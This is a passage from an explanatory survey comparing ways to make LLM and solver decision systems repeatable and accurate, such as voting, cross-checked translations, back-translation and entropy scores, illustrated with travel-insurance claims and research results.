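| ProntoQA | 37.21% | 44.73% | 75.67% |
| ProofWriter, with Prover9 | 42.33% | 55.10% | 72.66% |

Some of the gain may come from training on mixed vocabulary rather than from the concept tables. The ordinary translations came from the original problems, while the paper's description suggests that the other training set included reworded ones.

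### Would the model alone have coped better?

Li and colleagues never had a model answer the reworded problems without a solver. The additional methods in their Appendix E also translate the problems and then use a solver. Their study therefore shows that translating and solving is fragile to rewording, but not that it is more fragile than having the model answer directly. A model that answers directly doesn't need consistent symbols, but mixed vocabulary could still lead it to wrong answers.

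Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 520 logic questions, with and without a prover. They added irrelevant sentences to the problems instead of rewording them. Without a prover, average accuracy stayed between 73% and 74% whatever they added. With a prover, it started at about the same level and fell by 4 to 11 points. Sentences that looked like premises, such as "All dresses are clothes", lowered accuracy more than facts from Wikipedia did, probably because the models were more likely to translate them.

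Much of this loss came from formulas that broke the rules of the notation, because the system then guessed at random. The three weakest models produced valid formulas for at most 37% of the problems. When the formulas were valid, the prover's answers were more accurate than the models' own for most kinds of added sentence. A system that let the model answer directly whenever translation failed would probably have lost less.

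Adding a solver can also reduce repeat stability. *Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, eight times on 300 problems from each of three logic tests, at a temperature of 0.7. On the original ProofWriter problems, the model got 79% right when it answered directly and 57% when it translated them for a prover. Its pass^4, the probability that four attempts all succeed, was 70% for direct answers and 29% for translations.

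After Yu and colleagues trained the model with help from a larger one, translation became more accurate than direct answering on ProofWriter (91.0% vs. 85.5%), but its pass^4 was slightly lower (76.3% vs. 78.1%). Translation's remaining errors must therefore have been spread over more problems than those of direct answering. A slip in notation can probably happen on almost any problem, whereas a model answering directly tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard ones.

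None of these experiments used a fixed rule base. When Nair and colleagues reworded questions about baggage fees, their hybrid system with fixed rules lost far less accuracy than the model alone. So whether a solver makes a system more or less sensitive to wording seems to depend largely on how much the model has to formalize for each case.

### Newer translators

The models in SoLT are now old, and newer ones probably drift less. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on a harder task, translating mathematics into Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

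Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, used fixed rules to make small wording changes to theorems, such as replacing "if" with "whenever". They report that GPT-5.4 and three other OpenAI models produced equivalent translations for only 19 to 56% of pairs of original and reworded theorems. When they sent identical text twice, 50 times per model, the two outputs were always identical.

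The first figure is hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues say they count a translation as non-equivalent if it doesn't compile (Lean rejects the code). But both translations compiled in only 7 to 21% of pairs, so the share of equivalent pairs should be no higher than that.

Their compile counts give a clearer measure. For GPT-5.4, only about 3 to 4% of pairs had a translation that compiled under one wording but not the other, compared with 10 to 11% for the older o4-mini. Most translations failed under both wordings, which reflects limited ability more than sensitivity to wording. When both translations compiled, they usually meant the same thing.

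*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) paraphrased both theorems and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully correctly translated between 17.2% and 22.5% of a set of competition problems, depending on the style of the text. Some models did better on a paraphrase than on the original. Neither study deliberately used different words for the same concept within a text, so they don't show how much symbol drift remains in current models.

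### A vocabulary fixed in advance

Choosing the symbols before translation starts can also prevent drift. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) does this for each problem. The model first lists the predicates, then writes all the formulas with them. If the list contains only `Student`, the model has no `Pupil` to use, but it could put both words on the list.

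A fixed rule base goes further because its list of predicates exists before the letter arrives. In ATA, the model can't invent a predicate for "sibling" when a policyholder uses that word instead of "sister". It has to decide whether the text supports `relative`, which comes with a written definition. A program can also reject any symbol that isn't on the list, as the solver for the ordering puzzles did.

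However, the model needs to be given the list. Lean's large library of existing definitions is also a fixed vocabulary, but the models apparently had to recall its names from training. On university-level theorems, 34 to 50% of the compile failures that Feng and colleagues examined came from names that don't exist in the library, such as `SimpleGroup` instead of `IsSimpleGroup`.

Even with a closed vocabulary, the model must decide which facts a sentence supports. If the list contains both `sick` and `injured`, the model could choose either predicate for a letter about a sister who "hurt her back", and a small change in wording could change its choice. Clear definitions reduce this problem, but the model still has to apply them. If a policy covers something that the vocabulary lacks, the system will miss it however the letter is worded.

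The list also can't include the people in a letter, because they differ from claim to claim. Suppose the policyholder writes that her sister was due to travel with her, and later that Anna has pneumonia. If the model creates both `SISTER` and `ANNA`, it may record `relative(SISTER, HOLDER)` and `sick(ANNA)`. Both predicates are on the list, but the prover can't conclude that a relative is sick. ATA's initial list of people reduces this risk, but the model still has to identify Anna as the sister.

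## Majority votes and cross-checked translations

A model that mistakes Anna and the sister for two people on one run may recognize them as one person on the next. An insurer can use this variation by running the model several times, then either taking the most frequent decision or comparing the translations and abstaining when they differ.

### A vote of five

The simplest method needs no solver. The insurer sends the letter to the model five times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ, and takes the decision that at least three answers support. Researchers call this self-consistency. If each answer is right with independent probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

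$$P_5=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p=0.8$ this is 94.2%. Two single answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, or 32%, while two votes differ only 10.9% of the time.

This assumes that every claim has the same 80% chance of being answered correctly. In practice, that chance varies from claim to claim, and so does the benefit of voting.

| Single answer right | Vote of five right | Two single answers differ | Two votes differ |
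|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 32% | 10.9% |
| 55% | 59.3% | 49.5% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 48% | 43.3% |

Voting nearly eliminates flips on easy claims but barely reduces them when the model is evenly split. In the last row, the model tends towards the wrong answer, so voting makes the wrong decision more likely.

Voting can also increase the effect of wording. Suppose a model answers "covered" 70% of the time for one version of a letter and 30% of the time for another. Single answers to the two versions differ 58% of the time, but majority votes of five answers differ 73% of the time, because voting makes the decision on each version more repeatable. If a wording misleads the model on every attempt, a vote of five gives the same wrong answer as a single attempt.

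Different models can share an error too. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, includes the example of a pensioner who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park. Admission costs $35.75 with the full senior discount. She can get in for $35.34 by buying park credits at 60 cents on the dollar, even though using credits reduces her discount. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount and confirmed the chatbot's answer that she could not afford the visit, so a vote between them would have unanimously supported the wrong answer.

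The same problem appeared in their larger test, where a single model judge approved 35 of 558 answers that should not have been approved. A majority vote of three judges also approved 35, and a unanimous vote approved 30. If the three judges had made mistakes independently at the single judge's rate, they would be expected to unanimously approve fewer than one of the 558.

### Three translations that must agree

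The AWS service Automated Reasoning checks compares translations instead of decisions. A language model first translates the policy into a fixed rule base, in which every variable has a written description. Experts can read the rules in simple English, test them on cases that a solver generates, and correct them. Three language models then translate each question and answer into a premise $P$ and a conclusion $C$, using only the variables of the rule base.

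Suppose a chatbot tells the policyholder, "Your sister fell ill after you booked, so your cancellation is covered." The premise is that a relative is sick, that the holder cancelled, and that she did not know of the illness when booking. The conclusion is that she is covered. A solver compares these translations by meaning, so the order of the conditions doesn't matter. The confidence in a pair of premise and conclusion is the share of the three translations $T$ that imply it without ruling out the premise:

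$$\text{confidence}(P,C)=\frac{\big|\{T:\ T\models(P\Rightarrow C)\ \text{and}\ T\not\models\neg P\}\big|}{3}$$

Here $\models$ means "implies". By default the service requires a confidence of 3/3 and otherwise reports that the translation is ambiguous. If the translations agree, the solver checks the pair against the rules. It can find that the conclusion follows from the rules, contradicts them, or is not settled by them. In the last case it returns one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. If a letter doesn't mention when the sister fell ill, the two scenarios could differ on that date, so the insurer would know to ask about it.

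The confidence test checks whether the other translations imply a given translation, but not whether it implies them. Suppose only one of the three models adds the condition that the holder did not know of the illness. A rule with fewer conditions implies the same rule with more, so the other two translations imply this model's version, which gets 3/3. The version without the condition gets only 2/3. Under the published formula, one model's reading can therefore pass while the reading shared by the other two counts as ambiguous. An insurer would be wise to treat such a mixed result as an abstention.

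### Sound because it rarely approves

An and colleagues tested the service, using rules that no expert had corrected, on 563 answers about policy documents, 377 valid and 186 not. They ran each answer through it three times, for 1,689 decisions. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that approve an invalid answer.

| Method | Valid answers confirmed, of 1,131 | Wrong approvals, of 558 | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
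|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| One model judging directly, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

At the setting that reaches 99.4% soundness, the service failed to confirm 962 of 1,131 valid answers, or 85%. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness, and An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the score. They argue that a wrong approval does more harm in a regulated industry than a referral to staff. That is reasonable, but an insurer also needs to know how often approvals are wrong, and about one in 18 was.

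The agreement requirement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also removed almost half of the right ones. Dropping approvals at random until the same number remained would have left about 14 wrong ones. Most of the gain in soundness therefore came from approving less often, and the difference between 14 and 10 could be chance.

In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook, who co-wrote the paper, says Amazon's service "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". This is easy to misread as the share of all decisions that were right, which was 42.4% at the strictest setting in the paper's test.

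Several hours of expert corrections to the rules for an airline's refund policy raised the share of valid answers confirmed from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero. But only 18 of the 62 test answers were invalid, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong approvals is still 15%. About two thirds of the tests were also not held out from the correction work.

The paper doesn't give a flip rate, but its counts show that the service wasn't fully repeatable. If every answer had received the same verdict in all three runs, each count of confirmed answers would be a multiple of three. Neither 169 nor 10 is, so at least one valid answer and one invalid answer passed in some runs and failed in others.

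Requiring translations to agree can make outcomes less repeatable. The table below is based on the assumptions that three translations err independently and that an error reverses a two-way decision.

| Each translation right | One translation: two runs differ | Three must agree: claims sent to staff | Three must agree: two runs differ at all | Three must agree: two runs give opposite decisions |
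|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 48% | 51% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 14% | 24% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 0.0002% |

Cross-checking translations almost eliminates opposite decisions, but a policyholder who submits the same letter twice is more likely to get different outcomes, usually a decision one time and a referral to staff the other. This is acceptable if staff answer quickly and consistently. The same applies to the two-attempt check on tax bills, which compares final amounts instead of translations.

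### A solver against a vote on a laptop

Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, compared a five-sample vote with a solver on ordering puzzles, using small models on a laptop. The task is to find the order of up to seven objects from clues such as "the van is newer than the truck". For the solver, the model translates each clue into a statement such as `before(a,b)` or `position(a,3)`. A program checks each statement against the sentence it came from and repairs common errors, such as two objects in the wrong order. The solver then tries every possible ordering.

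| Model and puzzles | Direct answer | Vote of five | Solver, no source check or repair | Solver with both | Time: vote | Time: solver with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, simple order | 67.5% | 70.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 11.6 s | 8.3 s |
| Qwen3-4B, order and positions | 31.7% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 93.3% | 16.5 s | 11.3 s |
| Qwen3-4B, groups of objects | 85.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 14.1 s | 16.1 s |
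| Gemma-3n-E4B, order and positions | 35.0% | 35.0% | 10.8% | 37.5% | 17.4 s | 10.9 s |

On the first two sets, the full system was faster and far more accurate than the vote, and it needed one model call instead of five. A vote that stopped as soon as the leading answer looked secure still needed more than four calls on average and was no more accurate. On puzzles with seven objects and fixed positions, Qwen3-4B got 2.5% right when it answered directly and none with the vote, because other answers outvote the right ones when right answers are that rare.

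The checks and repairs made the difference, not the solver. Without them, the solver did worse than the vote on three of the four sets and about as badly on the fourth. For the puzzles with positions, the repairs raised the share of necessary statements present in usable form from 47.5% to 98.2%. The researchers had also kept only puzzles whose clues a fixed program could translate. When such a program did the translation, the solver got all 120 right without any language model. Repairs of this kind will be much harder to write for a policyholder's letter.

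The comparison also favors the translation, which had at least 1,024 tokens, while each sample in the vote had at most 128 for both reasoning and answer. A vote over longer answers might have done much better on puzzles with seven objects.

In a small repeat test of three runs on 12 puzzles, Qwen3-4B with the full system got all 12 right each time. The vote's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, equivalent to one extra puzzle in one run. The full system ran at temperature zero on a laptop with no other users, while the vote ran at 0.7, so this difference doesn't show that the solver made the answers more repeatable.

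### Translating back into words

An insurer can also check a single translation by having the model turn the formula back into ordinary language. *VeriTrans* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,100 logic puzzles whose conditions are either compatible or contradictory. The system scores the reconstructed text by how many words it shares with the original, giving more weight to rare words, and accepts the formula if the score is at least 75 out of 100.

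The check accepted 67.7% of the puzzles, and the system got 94.2% of those right. Without the check, the system got 94.46% of all puzzles right. The check therefore rejected about a third of the puzzles without improving accuracy, because the system was also right on about 95% of the rejected ones.

The score did detect wrong formulas. When it was at least 90, 98.3% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 54.1% when it was below 70. But a wrong formula often gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, if the model drops one condition from a compatible set, the rest are still compatible. Consistent with this, the system got 99.8% of the compatible puzzles right but only 89.1% of the contradictory ones. Checking formulas is more useful when the decision depends on details, as it does for a tax bill.

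Shared words are a crude measure of meaning. Leaving out "not" barely changes the score, while replacing "ill" with "unwell" lowers it even though the meaning is the same. The measure may therefore penalize policyholders who don't use the policy's vocabulary. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) avoids the problem by translating the reconstructed text back into logic and using a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They were equivalent for 135 of 144 requirements, and for all 144 after one round of repairs. But if the model mistranslated the original text, the reconstruction can repeat the error, and the two formulas will still match.

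In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling check formalizations against concrete examples instead. For the travel policy, the model could describe a policyholder who knew of the illness before booking, and the solver would check that the formal rule rejects her claim. Formalizations that passed such checks almost always led to right answers, but some formalizations did not pass.

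### Estimating doubt from several translations

Agreement can also serve as a graded warning. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, had models write five solver programs for each question and counted how often each program used each construction of the formal language. If a construction $A$ can continue in several ways with shares $p_i$, its entropy is

$$H(A)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

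One of their examples is the sentence "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed", which leaves open whether the hard-work condition applies to people who study math. The entropy at that point would be 0.97 bits if three of five programs used one structure and two used the other, and zero if all five used the same one.

On logic tasks, this kind of score rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one more than 93% of the time. The usual measure, based on token probabilities, failed to identify the errors. Ganguly and colleagues then combined several scores and withheld the few most doubtful answers, which removed between 14% and 100% of the errors. The range is wide because different scores worked best on different tasks. An insurer would need past claims with known decisions to learn which score works for its own letters.

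The entropy measures differences in form, so two programs with the same meaning can still register as uncertainty. A solver that tests whether programs are equivalent ignores these differences, but it gives no partial warning when all translations agree. Neither method detects a misreading that all five programs share.

Some disagreement comes from the text itself, because an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formalization (*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, 2026). In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), several models translate a specification, a program works out how their formulas differ, and the models revise them until they agree. This should lead to fewer abstentions than refusing to answer whenever the translations disagree. But agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between independent translations, and on an ambiguous policy it may hide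 a question that the insurer should settle.

### A form instead of a solver

Having a model fill in a structured form before it answers can reduce variation in its answers without any formal logic. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* had 26 models make decisions in Korean-language scenarios about student life. Before deciding, each model had to fill in a form that separated facts, assumptions and emotional signals. The form made repeated answers more similar, and a control form that was structured but lacked these three categories produced about 45% of the gain.

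Putting the answer into a machine-readable format did not help on its own. The apparent improvement came from the field names the texts shared, and it disappeared when the researchers compared only the contents of the fields.

The models also received their own earlier output as context. In the newer models, the share of decisions that changed fell from 38.5% to 6.9% with the form. Only the full form, with its three categories, both made answers more similar and reduced these changes. The result is therefore good evidence that structure alone makes answers more alike, but weaker evidence that it stabilizes decisions. Showing a model its earlier output is also a different test from sending it the same letter twice. The study did not measure whether the decisions were right.

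### What each method costs and leaves unstable

The methods differ in how many model calls they need, how many cases they answer, and which kind of variation they leave in place.

| Method | Model calls per case | Coverage | Remaining variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 5 | Every case with a majority | Evenly split claims and misleading wordings |
| Solver with source checks and repairs (Ramírez and Alvarez) | 1 | 98% of Qwen3-4B's puzzles with positions | Sentences the program can't repair |
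| Three translations that must agree (An and colleagues) | 3, taking 5 to 15 seconds | 15% of valid answers confirmed | Whether the case gets a decision at all |
| Translation back into words (Liu and colleagues) | 2 | 68% of puzzles | Which wordings pass the check |
| Entropy over five translations (Ganguly and colleagues) | 5 | Depends on the chosen cutoff | Cases close to the cutoff |
| Structured form | 1 | Every case | The contents of the fields |

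The coverage figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A majority vote suits an insurer that has no formal rules and must decide every claim. If staff can take over doubtful claims, cross-checking three translations protects better against opposite decisions. A form adds little enough overhead to be combined with either method. The concept table that reduced symbol drift is one example, although it doubled the length of the output.

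Most of these checks repeat a single wording. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, add a second wording. Their system checks a model's reasoning by translating each step into Prolog twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly. If the two versions differ widely, it treats the difference as a possible translation error before attributing it to the reasoning. An insurer could translate each letter twice in the same way and send the claim to staff when the original and the restatement produce different facts. That would catch the letter about the sister and Anna if only one of the two translations recorded them as the same person. If neither did, the translations would agree and the insurer would reject a valid claim.

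## Repeatable answers that are wrong

Comparing runs, translations or restatements can reveal only errors that differ between attempts, so a mistake that occurs every time looks the same as a correct answer. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) found such mistakes in a task for which a statistical program supplies a reference answer.

### Genes from one table

The task is based on a differential expression analysis from cancer research, which compares gene activity in lung tumours and the lymph nodes that drain them. For each gene, the program DESeq2 estimates the size of the difference and calculates an adjusted p-value. If a researcher selects every gene with an adjusted p-value up to 0.10, no more than about 10% of the selected genes should be false discoveries on average. In Riasat's table, no gene had a value of 0.05 or less, 35 had values between 0.05 and 0.10, and 127 between 0.05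 and 0.15.

Riasat gave this table to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 and ran each instruction ten times at temperature zero. Some instructions asked for every gene within a range of p-values, which requires only a simple check of each row. Others asked for the 20 most promising of the 127 genes. The scores in the first five rows below are Jaccard similarities, the number of genes two lists share divided by the number of different genes in both lists together:

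$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values up to 0.05: agreement with the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Values from 0.05 to 0.10: agreement with the reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20: agreement with the reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 20: agreement between runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 20: agreement between two versions of the instruction | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
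| Invalid gene names per run in a ranked list | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Each model returned the same top 20 genes in all ten runs, and stability was near-perfect on the other tasks too. Yet GPT-5.2's top 20 shared five genes with the reference, and Claude's shared none. A random choice of 20 from the 127 genes would share about three.

The second row shows an example of a repeatable mistake. Riasat also reports the share of the shorter list that the longer one contains, which was 100% for Gemini. Together with the Jaccard score of 0.28, this implies that Gemini's list included all 35 correct genes and had 123 to 127 genes in total. Gemini probably returned all 127 genes, as if the upper limit had been 0.15 instead of 0.10. GPT-5.2's two scores fit a list of 46 genes that included 26 of the 35 correct ones.

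Claude's errors were more basic. In the first task, the correct answer was an empty list, so Claude's score of zero means it named genes when none qualified. In the ranking task, it returned 20 names per run that were not in the table. It may have failed to read the table, and Riasat doesn't describe a check for this. A program could catch such names by looking them up in the table, even without knowing the correct answer.

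Some of the low scores may not be errors. The reference top-20 list ranks genes only by adjusted p-value, but under the instruction, the model should also consider the size of the difference. GPT-5.2 may therefore have followed the instruction at least as well as Gemini, which scored perfectly. The two versions of the instruction differ in more than wording, because the second makes the size of the difference the main criterion. Gemini could be right to have changed nearly its whole list, and Claude's identical lists are suspicious.

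The tasks with fixed p-value ranges are better evidence because they have only one correct answer. But they all come from a single table, so they can't show how common such mistakes are. Also, even when ten runs of one instruction give the same list, the chance that the next run gives a different one could still be as high as 26%.

### Errors that repetition can't reveal

When there are only two possible decisions, a model that is always wrong on a case repeats its answer as reliably as one that is always right. For amounts such as tax bills, let $y$ be the correct amount and $\hat y$ the system's answer. The average squared error over many runs of one case is then

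$$E\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]=\big(E[\hat y]-y\big)^2+\text{Var}(\hat y)$$

The first term is the systematic error, the distance between the system's average answer and the correct one. The second is the random error, the spread of the answers around their own average. Repeated runs measure only the random error, because measuring the systematic error requires knowing the correct answer.

Suppose Alice owes $5,527. One system always answers $5,827. Another system's answers vary, with a mean of $5,527 and a standard deviation of $300. Both have the same mean squared error, but repeating the question reveals only the second system's error. Averaging nine independent runs would reduce the second system's typical error to $100 and leave the first system's at $300.

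### A misread clause

In a hybrid system with a fixed rule base, a single misread clause can cause a systematic error. Suppose the travel policy excludes a claim if the policyholder knew of her sister's illness when she booked. The model writes a rule that excludes the claim if the sister was already ill then, whether or not the policyholder knew. If 400 of 10,000 claims come from people who learned of an existing illness only after booking, the system wrongly rejects all 400.

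Rerunning the claims doesn't reveal the problem, and neither does rewording the letters or replacing the model that extracts the facts. The flip rate is zero, and every rejection follows correctly from the stored rule.

Suppose another system has the correct rule but makes a random mistake on 4% of claims. It also gets about 400 decisions wrong, but two runs disagree on about 7.7% of claims, so a repeat test clearly reveals the problem. A policyholder who submits her letter again will probably get the right decision, but with the misread clause she would get the same wrong decision every time. The harm from the misread clause also falls entirely on policyholders in the same situation.

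The argument for fixed rules is that someone can find an error and correct it once. If the insurer's staff check 100 random decisions against the policy, they have a 98% chance of seeing at least one wrong decision in either system. In the system with the misread clause, one wrong rejection leads them to the faulty condition. They can correct it, rerun all the old claims and pay the people they wrongly turned away. In the other system, the same check would find about four random mistakes and leave about 396 undiscovered. Peer and Stabinger's corrections to their travel rules show that such repairs can matter far more than variation between runs.

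A majority vote can correct random errors without anyone having to find them first, so the defence goes too far if it treats them as beyond repair. If the 400 random mistakes were independent and equally likely on every claim, a majority vote of five attempts would reduce them to about six. A vote would not correct the misread clause, because all five attempts use the same rule.

Fixed rules therefore have the advantage when people compare them with the policy, when the insurer has test cases with known decisions, and when it reopens old claims after a correction. Without these checks, a misread clause can do more harm than scattered mistakes. Errors in rarely used clauses are especially hard to catch. If an error affected only ten claims in 10,000, the check of 100 decisions would have less than a 10% chance of including one of them. Reviewers can also misread a clause the same way the model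 did, especially if it has two defensible meanings, as Section 121 of the US tax code did.

The defence also depends on having a written rule that determines the decision. In Riasat's experiment, the models chose the genes themselves. For the top 20, they also had to describe their method in one sentence, but nothing forced the list to follow from that sentence. If a model had instead written a filter for a program to run, the error would have been easy to see:

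```python
0.05 < padj <= 0.15
```

Here `padj` is the adjusted p-value. A reader who knows that the limit should be 0.10 can correct this line, and the correction applies to every gene. If a model decides alone, an engineer can only change the instructions or retrain the model, and either may affect other decisions. Batch-invariant arithmetic would make such a model's mistakes repeatable but no easier to correct.

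Systematic errors in fact extraction are an intermediate case. If a model never recognizes "laid up in bed" as a sign of illness, the mistake is in the extraction step, not the stored rules. The insurer can add the phrase to the written definition of `sick`, but must then test whether the model applies the new definition.

### The case against a single output

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to deterministic inference itself. They argue that evaluators who look only at a model's greedy output miss rare failures, correct solutions the model could have found, and the model's uncertainty about its answer.

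Greedy decoding can return a different answer from the one the model gives most often when it samples. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Not covered" 40% of the time, and with "Covered", "Payable" or "Approved" 20% of the time each. Greedy decoding always returns "Not covered", although 60% of sampled replies would approve the claim. A majority vote over nine samples would approve it 73% of the time. This problem disappears if the developer allows only two replies, but it can recur when a model writes out its reasoning first, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same decision.

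Joshi and colleagues compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling in several experiments, mostly on open models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives one example from each of four of these experiments.

| Experiment and model | One greedy output | Several samples | How the samples counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording, GPT-4o | 75–84% | 87–93% | Majority of ten |
| Summaries that met all requirements, LLaMA-3 | 48% | 64% | Best-scoring of eight |
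| Reasoning problems solved, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | At least one of 16 correct |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | At least one of eight harmful |

The first experiment used 17 models and four tests from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Voting preserved more of the accuracy than greedy decoding on nearly every test, though greedy decoding was slightly better for Vicuna-7B when judging whether a text was positive or negative. In another experiment, models judged sentiment and sarcasm in reviews and online comments. For most models, greedy decoding was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a vote of 16.

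These figures are weak evidence. The paper calls the values in its reasoning table "simulated", and its table on harmful requests also refers to simulations. A chart of accuracy against the number of samples has "Placeholder" in its caption. Some of the numbers also conflict. DeepSeek's greedy decoding failed on 33% of problems, and the paper reports that at least one sample was correct in 31% of those failures. Sampling could therefore have gained at most about ten points, but the table reports a gain of 15.

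The comparisons also favour sampling. In the summary experiment, a program chose the best of eight summaries using the same scores that later determined success, and one of these scores used a human-written reference summary. An insurer has no reference decision for a new claim. The reasoning experiment gave credit if any of 16 attempts was correct, which resembles the pass@k measure used for code. Some of its problems were yes-or-no questions, on which 16 coin tosses would have a more than 99.99% chance of giving at least one right answer.

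Even without these experiments, greedy decoding can't show how often a model fails on a given input, because repeated runs will show the failure either every time or never. If 1% of the model's sampled outputs for that input are harmful or wrong, 16 independent samples have a 15% chance of including at least one of them.

### Sample in tests, fix the output in use

A builder of decision systems can accept much of this and still want repeatable decisions. The builder can sample each case many times during testing to find where the model is uncertain, then have the deployed system give one fixed output per input. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept exact repeatability for software tests and for audits that must reconstruct past behaviour, but they object to making it the default for deployment and evaluation. *FROST*, by Bharati, Shabbir and Gao, also combines sampling with fixed output,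 using deterministic output from a large model and targeted sampling from a smaller one.

In a hybrid system, the builder can have the model translate the same letter several times and compare the results. Suppose 16 translations all contain `sick(SISTER)`, but only nine state that the policyholder did not know of the illness when she booked. The builder then knows which definition to clarify or which question to add to the claim form. Before anyone approves the rules, the builder can test them the same way, by having the model formalize the policy several times and using a solver to look for claims on which the versions disagree.

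A system can produce repeatable output without greedy decoding by drawing five samples with five fixed seeds and taking the majority decision. On an unchanged server with batch-invariant arithmetic, the result is fully repeatable, and the insurer keeps the benefits of voting. The objection about missed solutions doesn't apply here, because it concerns using only one greedy path.

The answer to the objection about rare failures is only partial. An error that appears in 1% of samples does no harm if the fixed output for that letter is correct. But the next policyholder will describe the same situation in different words, and her letter may produce the error. Tests can estimate how often this happens, but a tester needs about 300 samples of one letter for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. The tester also has to measure the error rate of the fixed outputs, which can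 be higher or lower than the rate among samples.

Sampling during tests also doesn't identify uncertain letters that arrive later. For these, the insurer can draw extra samples in live use and send the claim to staff if the samples disagree. With fixed seeds, an identical letter will get the same treatment each time, but a reworded one may not. Without the extra samples, making the output repeatable can hide an arbitrary choice. For example, if a model would approve a claim in 51% of samples, a fixed seed gives the same decision every time, but another seed could have given the opposite one.

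Sampling can't expose the misread clause if the model misreads it the same way every time. The insurer needs a test case with a known correct decision, such as a claim from a policyholder who booked when her sister was already ill but only found out a week later. The policy covers her, so a single run would reveal the error if the system rejected her claim.
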